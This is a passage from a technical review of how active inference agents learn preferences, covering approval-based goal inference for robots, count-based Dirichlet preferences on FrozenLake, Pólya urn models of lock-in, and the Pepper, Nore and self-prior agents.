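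Paul, Sajid and colleagues (2023), in *On Efficient Computation in Active Inference*, adapted this rule to learn prior preferences. Their agent keeps a number c(o) for each observation. When it moves from one observation to the next and receives a reward r, it sets

c(oₜ) ← (1 − η) c(oₜ) + η exp(rₜ) c(oₜ₊₁),

with η = k/(k + t), where t is the time and k is a constant that they tuned by hand. The prior preference is the softmax of c, so experience changes the preference itself, but the environment still has to supply a reward at each step.

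The softmax makes the preference flatter than Todorov's theory would suggest. In the corridor, it turns desirabilities of 0.043, 0.192 and 1 into the preference (0.21, 0.24, 0.55). If each action has a certain result and the agent looks one step ahead with a precision γ of 1, an agent using the normalised desirabilities leaves the far end 82% of the time and takes 2.3 steps on average to reach the goal. With the softmax, it leaves only 54% of the time and takes 4.0 steps, while an agent moving without guidance takes 6. A higher γ would help, because the softmax keeps the ranking of the three states. But the differences between states shrink with distance from the goal. If each step costs 1, a state ten steps away has a desirability below 0.00005, and the softmax makes it almost indistinguishable from its neighbours. Paul and colleagues used a smaller cost per step, which slows this decline.

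Their rule also omits Todorov's correction for steps that the agent chooses itself, so the learned preference depends partly on how the agent behaved while learning it.

Paul and colleagues tested the method in three grid mazes with 50, 204 and 497 accessible squares. The agent started each episode on a random square, received ten points for reaching the goal and lost a little for every step. In the harder versions, 25% noise affected both its moves and its observations of its position. They compared it with a second active inference agent, which put its whole preference on the goal square once it had found that square. The second agent planned backwards from the goal over a horizon of 80 steps, using the recursion described earlier.

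Over 100 runs, the agent with the learned preference improved with practice but did worse than the one that planned ahead. The planning agent did about as well as Dyna-Q, a reinforcement learning algorithm that also learns a model of its environment. In the first episodes, both active inference agents took longer than an agent that moved at random, which Paul and colleagues attribute to exploration.

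In another test, the goal moved every ten episodes. The agent that planned ahead now outperformed Dyna-Q. The agent with the learned preference recovered faster than Q-learning, which did worse than moving at random. When the goal moves, the planner has to change only one entry in its preference, while the other agent has to revise its preferences for squares all over the maze. A new wall could also mislead the agent with the learned preference, just as a closed bridge can mislead one that learned its preference from an expert.

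The learned preference reduces the computation needed for planning. With 100 states, four actions and a horizon of 30 steps, scoring every sequence of actions would take about 10²⁰ calculations by Paul and colleagues' formula. Planning backwards takes 12,000, and looking one step ahead takes 400. Since 12,000 calculations are easily manageable in mazes this small, the case for learning the preference depends on larger problems that they did not test.

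### Inferring a target from approval and disapproval

A Z-learning agent has to receive a reward or recognise the goal when it gets there. *BATMAN* (Koudahl and de Vries, 2020) considers an agent that can do neither and must learn the goal from yes-or-no appraisals of its progress. The agent has a physical model, which predicts how its actions will move it, and a target model, which infers where it should go. The inferred target then becomes the centre of the physical model's prior preference.

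Ergul, van de Laar and colleagues, in *Learning Where to Park*, put this design on a small two-wheeled robot in the same year. A person knows where the robot should park and sends a 1 if its latest move has brought it closer, or a 0 if it hasn't. The target model assigns each position y a utility that falls with its distance from the target ô:

f(y) = −√( (y − ô)ᵀ e^λ (y − ô) ).

Here λ sets how sensitive the person is to distance. The probability of approval is σ( f(new position) − f(old position) ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). If λ is 2 in both directions, the average value the agent assumes at the start, the person approves with probability 0.94 when a move brings the robot 1 cm closer, but with probability only 0.57 when it brings the robot 1 mm closer.

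The agent uses Bayes' rule to infer the target from the person's appraisals. Suppose it considers two parking spots equally likely, one straight ahead and one straight behind, and knows exactly where it is. If it drives 1 cm forward and the person approves, the probability of the spot ahead rises from 0.5 to 0.94, and a second approval raises it to 0.996. On an open floor, an approval favours all the points that are nearer to the new position than to the old one. Appraisals of moves in different directions gradually narrow these points down to a small area. The actual robot learned more slowly than this because its model allowed for errors in its estimated position.

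The agent treats these appraisals as evidence about the goal and doesn't prefer approval for its own sake. If it did, it would have a reason to delay, because a robot that creeps closer 1 cm at a time gets approval 94% of the time, while a parked robot gets it only half the time under the same model.

To act, the agent draws one possible target at random from its current belief and plans as if that were the true one. Koudahl and de Vries also tried using the whole belief as the preference, but their agent performed worse because the uncertainties added up. Random draws make the agent try different places while it is unsure. But it plans each move as if it had nothing left to learn about the goal, so it never chooses a move to get a more useful appraisal.

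Koudahl and de Vries tested their agent on a simulated cart that started at position 10 on a rail and had to find position 20. A formula generated the appraisals. Over 500 steps, the agent learned the target and moved the cart close to it. Ergul and colleagues used a human observer instead. Their robot started at (0, 0) and had to find a target at (15, 30). Its best estimate came within 2 cm of the target after about 60 appraisals. The robot also recovered when someone turned it by hand on the way. Both papers show that the method can work, but they present individual runs and give no success rates.

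The designer still has to provide a lot. Ergul and colleagues built in how the controls would move the agent, that the target was a single fixed point, and that people judge a move by the change in distance. They also set the width of the preference, with a variance of 0.01, and the person provided only its centre. If the person changed their mind, the new appraisals would have to outweigh all the earlier ones.

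### Choosing what to ask

In *Active Inference for Interaction-Mediated Control of a High-Dimensional Robotic Arm*, Paterson, Stein and colleagues (2026) let the agent choose its questions. Their simulated arm has three to six links and shares its workspace with four round objects. The user wants the arm to cover two of them at once but never says which two. A controller proposes movements, and a second program, the broker, selects one to preview. The user indicates whether it is satisfactory, and the arm doesn't move until the user has answered.

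The broker assigns a probability to each of the six possible pairs of objects and picks the preview whose answer it expects to be most informative about them. This is epistemic value applied to the user's preferences. Even with a perfectly reliable user, the broker may need three answers, because two yes-or-no answers can distinguish only four cases.

After each answer, the broker updates its belief and sends the controller the probability pₖ that each object k is a target. The controller's log preference is

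−(1/2σ²) Σ pₖ (1 − φₖ)² + constant,

where φₖ runs from 0 to 1 as the arm covers object k, and σ here is a width that the designer sets. Leaving an object uncovered therefore costs nine times as much if its probability is 0.9 as it does if its probability is 0.1.

Four separate probabilities, one for each object, can leave out some of what the broker knows. If the broker has narrowed the targets down to either the two objects on the left or the two on the right, each object has a 0.5 probability of being a target. Each also has a probability of 0.5 when all six pairs are equally likely. The controller receives the same preference in both cases, so it can't choose one side to try first.

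Paterson and colleagues ran 576 episodes with the broker and another 576 in which the controller received the true targets. The broker did not always identify the right pair, so the arm often had to act on imperfect information, and it succeeded less often than when the controller had the true targets. The arm could still succeed when the broker had not identified the pair, because covering extra objects carried no penalty. The simulated user answered according to the same response model that the broker used to interpret the answers, which a real person would not match so exactly.

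### Preferences that depend on the situation

Hearing aids are well suited to this kind of feedback, because users can tell when speech sounds wrong but can't specify the filter settings that would fix it. *A Probabilistic Modeling Approach to Hearing Loss Compensation* (2016) treated the choice of settings as an inference problem. *Reactive Environments for Active Inference Agents with RxEnvironments.jl* (2024) describes an agent that proposes new settings and runs on the user's phone, because the hearing aid has little computing power.

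Hidalgo-Araya, Trésor and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Generative Model for Spectral Speech Enhancement*, propose a hearing aid that learns from a "like" or "dislike", which the user gives with a gesture or a button. It would also infer the user's situation from the sound, such as being in a car or at home, and learn suitable settings for each. The parking robot had the same target in every situation, whereas the hearing aid could learn that a user prefers strong noise reduction in the car and little at home. However, it would need separate feedback for each situation. They tested the sound processing, which was competitive with similar methods, but left the learning of user preferences to later work.

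### Eliciting and calibrating a user's preferences

Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein (2024) discuss the problem more generally in *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction*, a theoretical paper without experiments. They treat the user and the computer as two agents, each part of the other's environment. A designer can fit a model of the user to recorded behaviour before building the system, or the system can infer the user's goals while they use it. Either way, someone has to elicit the preferences and calibrate their strength.

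Calibration matters partly because the agent has to weigh what it could learn by asking against the nuisance to the user. A yes-or-no answer provides at most 0.69 nats of information. If the designer sets the user's dislike of interruptions at 1 nat, an agent that looks one step ahead will never ask. At 0.1 nats, it will ask whenever it expects to learn more than that. Hidalgo-Araya and colleagues warn that most hearing-aid users won't put up with frequent adjustments, especially if they can't hear an immediate improvement.

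The agent also needs an estimate of how reliable the person's appraisals are. In the example with two parking spots, it assumed that the person was right 94% of the time. If they are right only 70% of the time, their first two appraisals will both be wrong in 9% of cases, and in those cases the agent will assign a 99.6% probability to the wrong spot. Ergul and colleagues' agent can reduce this danger because it estimates λ along with the target, so contradictory appraisals can lower its confidence in the person's judgement.

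Murray-Smith and colleagues suggest that a computer could plan actions that match the user's preferences by using an active inference model of the user to predict their response to each action. But the user also forms expectations about the computer, so their responses are as ambiguous as an expert's demonstrations. For example, a user may reject a robot's move only because they don't realise it is taking a detour around an obstacle. If the system interprets the rejection as dislike, it will learn to avoid the place the user wanted it to reach.

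## Learning preferences by counting past outcomes, without reward

An agent without a demonstration, a goal or a user's feedback still has a record of what it has observed. In their FrozenLake paper, a 2019 preprint that a journal published in 2021, Sajid and colleagues turned this record into a preference. The agent counts how often it has experienced each outcome and prefers those it has experienced most.

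### The counting rule

The agent starts with a Dirichlet count of 1 for each outcome. On the frozen lake, the outcomes that matter are the three scores (positive, neutral and negative), so the counts start at (1, 1, 1) and each score has a preference of one third. After each observation, the agent adds one to the matching count and plans with the updated preference. The rule doesn't mark outcomes as good or bad, so the agent adds one for a fall just as it does for reaching the frisbee. The same rule can update all five sets of probabilities in a standard discrete model, according to *Introducing ActiveInference.jl*, which presents a software library for such agents.

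If the agent falls into the hole ten times, its counts become (1, 1, 11), with the scores in the order given above. The hole now has a preference of 11/13, or 0.846, and the other two scores have 0.077 each. The hole's log preference is higher than the frisbee's by log 11, or 2.40 nats. The preferences that Sajid and colleagues wrote by hand had a gap of 8 nats between frisbee and hole, and the agent would need about 2,980 falls to reach a gap that large by counting.

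Some agents use the expected value of the log probability instead of the log of the expected probability. *Structure learning enhances concept formation in synthetic Active Inference agents* gives the formula:

E( log P(oᵢ|C) ) = ψ(cᵢ) − ψ( Σ cⱼ ).

Here cᵢ is the count for outcome i, the sum runs over all outcomes, and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm for large counts but well below it for small ones. The hole's lead is ψ(11) − ψ(1), which equals 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10, or 2.93 nats. The difference matters most at the start, when a single fall gives a lead of 1 nat instead of 0.69. With either formula, the agent would have to visit the frisbee ten times for the two outcomes to be equally preferred.

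### Three experiments on the frozen lake

Sajid and colleagues introduced learning in stages. First they removed the agent's preferences and let it learn only the likelihood, starting with a count of 5 for every option. They ran this version 15 times. In its first episode, the agent moved along the top row and down to square 6 without visiting any square twice. In later episodes it kept trying new routes. A Q-learning agent that received no reward learned to move in a circle until its 15 steps ran out.

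Next, Sajid and colleagues held the likelihood fixed and let the agent learn its preferences, in ten runs. The agent came to prefer whichever it met first, the hole or the frisbee. Both squares trap the agent, so it kept observing the same score until the episode ended. They imagine an agent that met the hole first concluding, "I am the sort of creature that enjoys spending time in holes". In the calculation, this conclusion is only a larger number in one entry of a table. They show one agent of each kind but don't say how often each arose. They count both kinds as successful because each settles into consistent behaviour, although a designer might not want an agent that prefers holes.

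In the third experiment, again with ten runs, the agent learned both the likelihood and its preferences. At first every square was attractive because the agent could learn something there. After five episodes it went straight to the hole. The initial counts let its preferences form faster than its knowledge of the lake. One observation of a negative score raised the preference for that score from 0.33 to 0.50, but raised the predicted probability of seeing it again on the same square only from 0.33 to 0.375.

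For comparison, Sajid and colleagues tested 100 agents with flat preferences that experience couldn't change. These agents reached the frisbee in 44% of episodes and averaged 8.67 moves per episode, whereas agents with hand-written preferences needed about three.

### Preferences that depend on the time step

The agent kept a separate set of counts for each time step. It learned to prefer neutral scores for the first three steps and a particular square's score from the fourth step on. For the agent that learned both parts of its model, the paper describes this final preference once as the hole and once as the goal. In effect, the agent learned a series of intermediate goals like those that Torresan and colleagues supplied by hand.

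The early preference for safe ice reflects the layout of the lake. Squares 6 and 8 are both three moves from the start, so the agent observes a neutral score at the first three steps whatever it does. If a hole-seeking agent were placed beside the hole, its learned preferences would favour waiting on the ice until step four.

Because the agent stays trapped, a single fall is also counted many times. An agent that enters the hole at step four observes a negative score at every step from the fourth to the fifteenth, and adds one to the count for each of those 12 steps. If it instead kept a single set of counts for the whole episode, one fall would produce counts of (1, 4, 13) and a preference of 0.72 for the hole. The counts therefore measure how long an outcome lasted as well as how often the agent chose it.

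### Preference learning as an urn

Learned preferences affect which outcomes the agent brings about, and those outcomes change its preferences. In a simplified model of this feedback, the agent can bring about any outcome it chooses, and it chooses each one with a probability proportional to its preference raised to a power g. The higher g is, the more strongly the agent favours what it already prefers. If three outcomes have counts of 1, 1 and 2, the agent chooses the third with probability 0.41 when g is 0.5, 0.50 when g is 1 and 0.67 when g is 2.

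With g equal to 1, this is Pólya's urn, a classic model in probability theory. The urn starts with one ball of each colour. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, explains that the share of each colour settles at a value that depends on chance. Every final mixture is equally likely, whether there are two colours or three. Two identical agents on identical lakes could therefore end up with very different lasting preferences.

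Pemantle also shows that the probability of any sequence of draws depends only on how many balls of each colour it contains, not on their order. The agent's choices therefore have the same statistics as those of an agent that received a random but fixed mixture at the start and never learned. Someone who saw only the choices couldn't tell whether the agent had learned its preferences or had them from the beginning.

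Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023), in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, describe what happens at other values of g, with markets in mind, such as one where each electric car sold makes the next buyer more likely to choose electric. When g is below 1, the shares eventually become equal whatever the starting counts, though this can take a very long time. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) shows that, with two outcomes, the distance from an even split shrinks in proportion to n^−(1−g) after n choices. If g is 0.9, halving that distance takes about 1,000 times as many choices, so an agent with a limited lifetime would look much like one with g equal to 1.

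When g is above 1, the agent eventually chooses the same outcome every time. One way to show this is to give each outcome an imaginary clock that rings at random times. When an outcome has a count of k, its clock takes an average time of 1/kᵍ to ring, and each ring adds one to the count. The order of the rings has the same probabilities as the order of the agent's choices. Infinitely many rings of one clock take an average total time of 1 + 1/2ᵍ + 1/3ᵍ + …, which is infinite when g is 1 but about 1.64 when g is 2. When g is above 1, one clock therefore rings infinitely often while the others have rung only a finite number of times. Any outcome can become the one the agent keeps choosing, and the first few choices have the most influence on which one it is.

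### Which value of g an agent has

In an agent that uses expected free energy, the softmax has an effect similar to that of g, although the agent has no parameter by that name. Suppose that each policy leads with certainty to one outcome oᵢ, which then lasts for m steps, and that the counts are the same at each of those steps. If we ignore information gain, the policy's expected free energy is −m log P(oᵢ|C). With γ as the precision of policy selection, the softmax makes the policy's probability proportional to P(oᵢ|C) raised to the power γm, so g equals γm.

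On the frozen lake, an outcome reached at step four lasts for 12 steps. If the agent plans to the end of the episode with γ equal to 1, g is 12. After a single fall, a direct route to the hole is 2¹², or 4,096, times as probable as a direct route to the frisbee. In the urn with g equal to 12, the agent has a more than 99.9% chance of repeating its first outcome forever. This would explain why the simulated agents' first outcomes mattered so much. An agent that always takes its most probable action behaves as if g were infinite.

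The urn model also assumes that all outcomes are equally easy to reach. This holds for the frisbee and the hole, since each has three shortest routes from the start. If one outcome were easier to reach, Gottfried and Grosskinsky's results imply that its share would eventually be close to 100% when g is 1. When g is above 1, a harder outcome could still come to dominate after an early run of luck.

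Unreliable actions weaken the feedback. Pemantle describes Friedman's urn, in which each draw of one colour also adds some balls of the other. Even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of its own colour and only one of the other, the shares eventually become equal. An agent whose actions sometimes produce the wrong outcome is in a similar position. If there are two outcomes and actions produce the wrong one 10% of the time, the agent develops a lasting bias only if g is above 1.25. Even then, it obtains its less preferred outcome at least 10% of the time, so that outcome's count keeps growing.

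### Epistemic value, initial counts and learning rate

Epistemic value can send the agent to places it doesn't yet prefer, so it affects which outcomes the agent counts first. An agent that is learning its likelihoods also receives a bonus, called novelty, for observations that will improve them. Smith, Friston and Whyte, in *Active Inference Tutorial Scripts*, calculate it by giving each outcome a weight of

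½ ( 1/a − 1/Σa ),

where a is the outcome's likelihood count in a given state and Σa is the total for that state. Averaged over the predicted outcomes, this comes to (K − 1)/(2Σa) for K outcomes. For the three scores on an unvisited square, with initial counts of 5, the bonus is 0.067 nats. After ten observations it falls to 0.04.

Novelty thus fades as the agent explores, whereas its preference for a frequent outcome grows with the logarithm of the count. Novelty can broaden the agent's early experience, but it can't prevent the agent from settling on one outcome later. In the frozen lake, even this early exploration has a drawback, because the agent can't inspect square 6 or square 8 without being trapped there. Exploring the hole also adds 12 observations in favour of holes.

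Larger initial counts reduce the effect of early experience. When g is 1 and the counts start at (1, 1, 1), the final share of each outcome averages one third, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. Starting from (100, 100, 100) reduces the standard deviation to 3 points. When g is above 1, large initial counts delay the lock-in but don't prevent it, and a small initial difference can make one outcome much more likely to win. By a formula that Gottfried and Grosskinsky cite, an outcome that starts with a count of 104 against 96 wins about 84% of the time when g is 2. A designer could steer an agent by setting unequal initial counts, but would then be supplying part of the preference.

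The learning rate, α, sets how much each observation adds to its count. Sajid and colleagues included one in the version of the rule they later used for Pepper. With α equal to 0.1, ten falls change the counts from (1, 1, 1) to (1, 1, 2), and the preference for the hole reaches only 0.50. When the agent uses expected probabilities, only the ratio of the initial counts to the learning rate matters, so cutting α to a tenth has the same effect as multiplying the initial counts by ten. Neither change alters g, so if g is above 1 the agent will still lock onto some outcome, although a lower learning rate gives a designer more time to notice an unwanted preference.

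### The cost of reversing a learned preference

To cancel a preference for the hole, the agent must visit the frisbee as many times as it fell into the hole, so after 1,000 falls it needs 1,000 visits. *An Active Inference perspective on Neurofeedback Training* (2025) describes the same problem for beliefs in general, which become entrenched as Dirichlet counts accumulate. This entrenchment is why the Bayesian reinforcement learning agent took longer to recover each time the frisbee and the hole changed places.

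However, a learned preference is harder to correct than a mistaken belief. When that agent went to the wrong square, it saw that the frisbee wasn't there, which counted against its belief. But a hole-seeking agent strengthens its preference each time it finds a hole. Swapping the two squares wouldn't help much either, because the agent prefers a score rather than a particular square. It might visit the frisbee by mistake once or twice, but it would then look for the hole in its new position.

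The urn shows how unlikely the agent is to change its preference by itself. Suppose it chooses only between the frisbee and the hole, with counts of 1 and 11, and g is 1. The frisbee's final share will exceed one half with probability (1/2)¹¹. Its count must first equal the hole's, after which either outcome is equally likely to finish ahead. The probability that the counts ever become equal is therefore twice as large, (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. This probability is smaller if g is above 1.

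Forgetting can limit how strongly the agent comes to prefer the hole. Suppose the agent keeps its initial counts of 1 but, before each new observation, loses 10% of everything it has added to them. Repeated falls can then add no more than 10 to the hole's count, so the hole's lead over an unvisited frisbee never exceeds 2.40 nats. After 100 falls, seven visits to the frisbee are enough to reverse the preference, compared with more than 100 without forgetting. But the agent still prefers the hole when those visits begin, so unless it slips or explores, someone else has to take it to the frisbee.

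## Reward-free preference learning with a neural world model

On the small frozen lake, the agent had only three scores to count. A robot with a camera almost never receives exactly the same image twice, so if it counted whole images, nearly all would have the same count and none would stand out as preferred. Pepper, the agent that Sajid, Tigas and colleagues presented in 2021, instead counts the states that a neural world model infers from the images. A second version counts the category of tile the agent is standing on.

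### Training the world model

Pepper learns how its environment works before it learns what to prefer. Its world model, a recurrent state-space model like those of the robots described earlier, learns from images and actions that the agent records while exploring. A method called Plan2Explore guides this exploration by training several networks to make the same prediction and rewarding the agent for reaching places where their predictions differ.

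Suppose five networks predict the brightness of a spot behind a corner. If their predictions are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the variance is 0.08 and the agent has a reason to look there. If they all predict 0.5, the variance is zero. Exploring where the variance is high also keeps the agent from getting stuck on noise. In front of a screen of random static, the networks all learn to predict the average brightness, so the variance falls even though none of them can predict the next image.

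Once the world model is trained, the networks' weights stay fixed and only the preferences change. *Modelling non-reinforced preferences using selective attention* (Sajid, Tigas and colleagues, 2022) lists the settings for a later comparison, in which a state had 50 dimensions with 64 categories each. If each dimension can take any of its categories, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, too many to keep a count for each. Counting each dimension separately would need only 3,200 entries, but it would not record which values occur together. For example, if two on-off variables were both on half the time and both off the other half, separate counts would give a preference of 0.25 to each mixed combination, even though the agent has never experienced either.

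### The inner and outer loops

During an episode, Pepper infers the current state from the latest image and predicts where different action sequences would lead over the next 15 steps. It takes the first action of the sequence with the lowest expected free energy, observes the result and plans again.

This inner loop uses the agent's preferences without changing them. When the episode ends, an outer loop updates them by adding the states the agent passed through, or the tile categories it observed, to its Dirichlet counts. The counting rule is the same as on the small lake, but with a learned state in place of a score.

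To plan, Pepper uses Thompson sampling: it draws a preference distribution at random from the Dirichlet, much as the parking robot drew its target. With counts of (1, 1, 1), each of three states is the most preferred in a third of the draws. After one observation of the third state, that state is the most preferred in 61% of draws, and after ten observations, in 99.9%. So the agent tries out different preferences early on and becomes more consistent if it keeps observing the same states most often.

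If the agent's experience is evenly spread, the draws consistently give the states nearly equal probabilities. With counts of (1,001, 1,001, 1,001), the probability of each state varies by less than one percentage point from draw to draw, compared with 24 points at the start. The agent now reliably favours no state, rather than wavering between several strong preferences, so the other parts of expected free energy determine what it does.

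### The two forms of expected free energy

When Pepper learns preferences over states, with parameters D, its score for a single future step is

G = E( H( P(o|s) ) ) + KL( Q(s|π) ‖ P(s|D) ) − I( o; θ | s ).

The first two terms are the ambiguity and the risk. The third is the information that the agent expects the next observation to provide about θ, the parameters of its world model. When Pepper learns preferences over tile categories, the preference applies to observations and the score becomes

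G = − E( log P(o|C) ) − E( KL( Q(s|o, π) ‖ Q(s|π) ) ) − I( o; θ | s ).

Here the terms are preference satisfaction, information gain about the state (epistemic value), and information gain about the parameters. The agent estimates the last term from the disagreement among five networks.

The agent estimates the risk from a single imagined state, because averaging over all of them would take too long. In the earlier example with a preference of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), policy A predicted (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and had a risk of 0.045 nats. An estimate from one sample would be −0.13, 0.69 or 0, depending on which of the three outcomes the agent drew. These errors average out over many samples, but they can change which sequence looks best at any given step.

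Because the networks are frozen, the information term gives the agent a bonus for observations that would improve its world model, even though the model can no longer change. The networks' predictions for the same states continue to differ however often the agent visits them, so the bonus for those states never fades. On the small lake, by contrast, novelty declined as the agent explored. If Pepper settles down, it is because its preferences have become strong enough to outweigh the constant bonus.

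### A lake that keeps changing

Sajid and colleagues first tested Pepper on a version of FrozenLake with ordinary ice, holes, goals and intermediate goals. The environment's "reward" signal was only a label for the type of tile, with no value attached.

In one setting, the map never changed. In the others, it changed every 40, 20 or 10 steps, or at every step. These settings were labelled 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% volatility, respectively. The percentages only rank the settings, since at 50% the map changed on one step in 20. Each agent had 50 episodes to learn its preferences, and each setting was repeated with 10 random seeds.

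They measured exploration with the Hausdorff distance, which compares the squares the agent visited in two episodes. For every square in the first, find the distance to the nearest square in the second, and take the largest of these distances:

h(A, B) = max over a in A of ( min over b in B of |a − b| ).

If an agent moves two squares right from its starting point in one episode and two squares down in another, the distance between the two paths is 2. If it visits the same squares in both, the distance is 0. Sajid and colleagues interpret a large distance as exploration and a small one as preference satisfaction, because an agent that acts on settled preferences tends to repeat itself.

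The Hausdorff distance measures how much an agent's route varies between episodes, so it can understate or overstate how much of the lake the agent sees in each one. An agent that visits every square in every episode has a distance of zero, although it explores as widely as possible. An agent that repeats its usual route except for one excursion to a square three squares away from it has a distance of 3, however brief the excursion.

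For the agents that learned preferences over states, exploration followed an inverted U as volatility increased. They settled into repeated behaviour when the map never changed, explored most at 50% volatility and settled again at 100%. Part of the rise in exploration may come from the design of the experiment. In the 2022 comparison, agents on an unchanging lake always started on the same square, whereas those on changing lakes started somewhere new each time. If the original experiment did the same, the different starting points would have increased the distance between routes even if preferences hadn't changed. However, the starting points can't explain why the distance fell again at 100%.

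On an unchanging lake, the agent keeps meeting the same states, and its counts concentrate on a few of them. When the map changes from time to time, the counts spread over more states and the preference becomes flatter, which gives the information bonus more influence. The return to settled behaviour at 100% is harder to explain. Sajid and colleagues report that Pepper's preferences were bimodal in this setting, with two peaks rather than a flat shape.

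One possible reason is that the agent still controls some parts of the state, such as its position, even when it can't control the map. If the map changed at every step, the counts for the layout would spread evenly, but the counts for position could still build up. The length of the plans may matter too. If the map changes every 40 steps, 65% of 15-step plans finish before the next change, compared with 30% if it changes every 20 steps and none if it changes every 10. An agent on a fast-changing lake therefore can't plan to reach a particular arrangement of ice and holes, but it may be able to plan where it will stand.

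Agents that learned preferences over tile categories behaved much the same at every level of volatility. This is easy to explain if ordinary ice covers most of the lake on every map. Suppose an agent spends 80 of every 100 steps on ice. After 50 episodes, its preference for ice is about 0.80 whether or not the map has changed, and it can satisfy this preference on almost any route that avoids the other tiles.

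### Agents that faced the wall

Sajid and colleagues also tested Pepper in TileWorld, a three-dimensional environment. There, agents came to prefer grey walls and stood facing them.

The method makes this likely in several ways. An agent that keeps walking in a straight line will eventually reach a wall without looking for one. The wall then fills its view for as long as it stays there, and each step adds to the count. A blank wall is also easy to predict, which keeps the ambiguity low. Only the information bonus in the score might draw the agent away, and that bonus is small everywhere once the world model is well trained.

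Suppose an agent faces the wall for 40 of its first 100 steps and divides the other 60 equally among 30 other states. If all the counts start at 1, the wall has a count of 41 and each other state has 3, so the agent prefers the wall to any other state by 2.61 nats. Over a 15-step plan, standing still therefore scores about 39 nats higher than spending those steps in the other states, and the agent will move only if it expects to gain enough information elsewhere to offset that difference. Otherwise it keeps facing the wall in the next episode, which raises the wall's count further.

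The agent followed the method correctly, although an engineer would probably call the result a failure. It found a state that it could reach easily and maintain, and adopted that state as its preference. Here it could have turned round at any time, whereas it had no way out of the hole on the small lake.

In a further test, Sajid and colleagues removed the agents' accumulated counts, and the agents kept exploring. Since the world model was frozen, this suggests that the other agents stopped exploring because of their accumulated counts. After 50 episodes of 100 steps, an agent has made 5,000 observations, so one more episode can shift its preferences by only about 2%.

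Gradual forgetting, as in the example of the hole, would be a milder remedy. If the agent lost 10% of its accumulated counts after each episode of 100 steps, they would never exceed 1,000. But the agent would still come to prefer the wall if it kept meeting walls more often than anything else. Removing the counts altogether prevents this, but leaves the agent without a lasting preference.

### Later versions

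Sajid, Tigas and Friston (2022), in *Active inference, preference learning and adaptive behaviour*, again used the changing FrozenLake, with a fixed world model. They report that agents became confident in their preferences when the lake stayed the same, and that changes to the lake led to uncertain preferences and exploration. They compare such adaptive behaviour to wearing a raincoat in the rain and taking it off indoors.

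The raincoat is a hard example for an agent that learns by counting. Suppose someone spends 30% of their time in the rain with a coat on and the rest indoors without one. An agent that counts only whether it is wearing the coat will prefer not to wear it, by 0.85 nats, even in the rain. To learn the right behaviour, it has to count the coat and the weather together. It would then prefer to wear the coat in the rain, because it has no experience of being in the rain without one.

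The second follow-up from 2022 introduced Nore, short for non-reinforced preferences, which doesn't simply prefer what it has experienced most. After each episode, Nore selects a random 30% of its real experiences and mixes them with imagined ones, in which an exploratory planner looks for informative states. One network decides how much attention to give these memories, and another decides what to keep. With w as their combined output, the preference changes by

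P(s) ← β P(s) + α w,

where β controls how much of the old preference survives and α is the learning rate. A softmax then turns the result into probabilities. The two networks learn by maximising the entropy of the preference, so they are trained to keep it broad.

Sajid and colleagues compared Nore with Pepper on FrozenLake. In their example of one agent of each kind on an unchanging lake, Pepper's preferences strengthened with exposure, while Nore's kept shifting until the last episode. Nore explored more at 50% and 75% volatility, and its preferences weren't bimodal at 100% volatility.

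These results partly follow from the training objective. A distribution over 64 categories has its maximum entropy, 4.16 nats, when all the categories are equally likely, and a preference like that doesn't affect what the agent does. An agent trained towards this limit should explore more than one whose counts accumulate. Researchers could test whether attention contributes anything by comparing Nore with a version of Pepper whose preferences they flatten to the same entropy. Nore's imagined experiences are more distinctive, since they allow it to prefer a state it has never visited.

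Both follow-ups come from the group that developed Pepper. No other group appears to have published a replication of the volatility experiments.

In *Emergence of Goal-Directed Behaviors via Active Inference with Self-Prior*, Kim, Kanazawa and colleagues (2025) try to explain why infants reach for things without being rewarded for it. Their simulated agent learns a probability distribution over what it usually sees and feels, called a self-prior, and uses it as a preference. When they put a sticker on the agent's left arm, the sensation no longer matched its past experience, and it reached for the sticker with its right hand.

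In a simple version with discrete observations, the agent already knows what its actions do and learns only the self-prior, by counting how often it has made each observation. Suppose it has seen a bare arm 99 times and an arm with a sticker once. It prefers the bare arm by 4.6 nats, so it has a strong reason to remove the sticker. If it couldn't, another 98 observations of the sticker would make the counts equal, and it would no longer have a reason to try. For continuous sensations, Kim and colleagues use neural networks, and the agent learns its world model as well.

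In later work with the self-prior, a simulated infant with no sense of touch could see a sticker on its face only in a mirror, and it removed the sticker in about 70% of cases. Like surprise-minimising reinforcement learning, the self-prior makes an agent prefer what is familiar, as Pepper does when it stands at the wall. Here this preference leads to purposeful behaviour because the experimenter has disturbed something the agent can put right.

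### What the designer gives up

Sajid and colleagues warn that learning preferences without reward removes one way for a designer to control an agent. A designer can change the reward in reinforcement learning, or edit the distribution when preferences are handwritten. Pepper's preferences depend on what it happens to experience and refer to neural network states with no assigned meaning, so a designer may not see what the agent has come to prefer until it acts. Where control matters, Sajid and colleagues advise designers to set precise preferences under supervision.

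Large initial counts would protect such a preference only for a time. To keep an outcome at 0.9 or above after 5,000 contrary observations, the designer would need to give it an initial count of about 45,000, and more if the agent runs for longer. For an outcome that matters, the designer would do better to fix the preference permanently.

Kim and colleagues describe how to combine fixed and learned preferences. They divide observations into those the agent must maintain to survive and those that can vary safely. The preference for the first group is fixed, and the agent learns the preference for the second. Because the paper treats the two groups as independent, the total log preference is the sum of the fixed and learned parts. The experiments tested only the learned part, and the sum doesn't guarantee that the fixed part will outweigh it.

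A robot might have a fixed preference of 6.9 nats for a charged battery over an empty one. If it has seen the same wall 5,000 times and has never seen the view beside its charger, then with initial counts of 1 it prefers the wall by 8.5 nats. It will therefore choose facing the wall with an empty battery over standing at the charger with a full one. The designer could prevent this by making the battery preference stronger than any preference the counts can produce. With the gradual forgetting described above, the robot could never prefer a familiar view to an unseen one by more than 6.9 nats, so a fixed battery preference of 10 nats would be enough. This calculation assumes that the robot plans with its average preferences, because a random draw from the Dirichlet could occasionally produce a larger gap.

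## Whether an agent should prefer what it has often experienced

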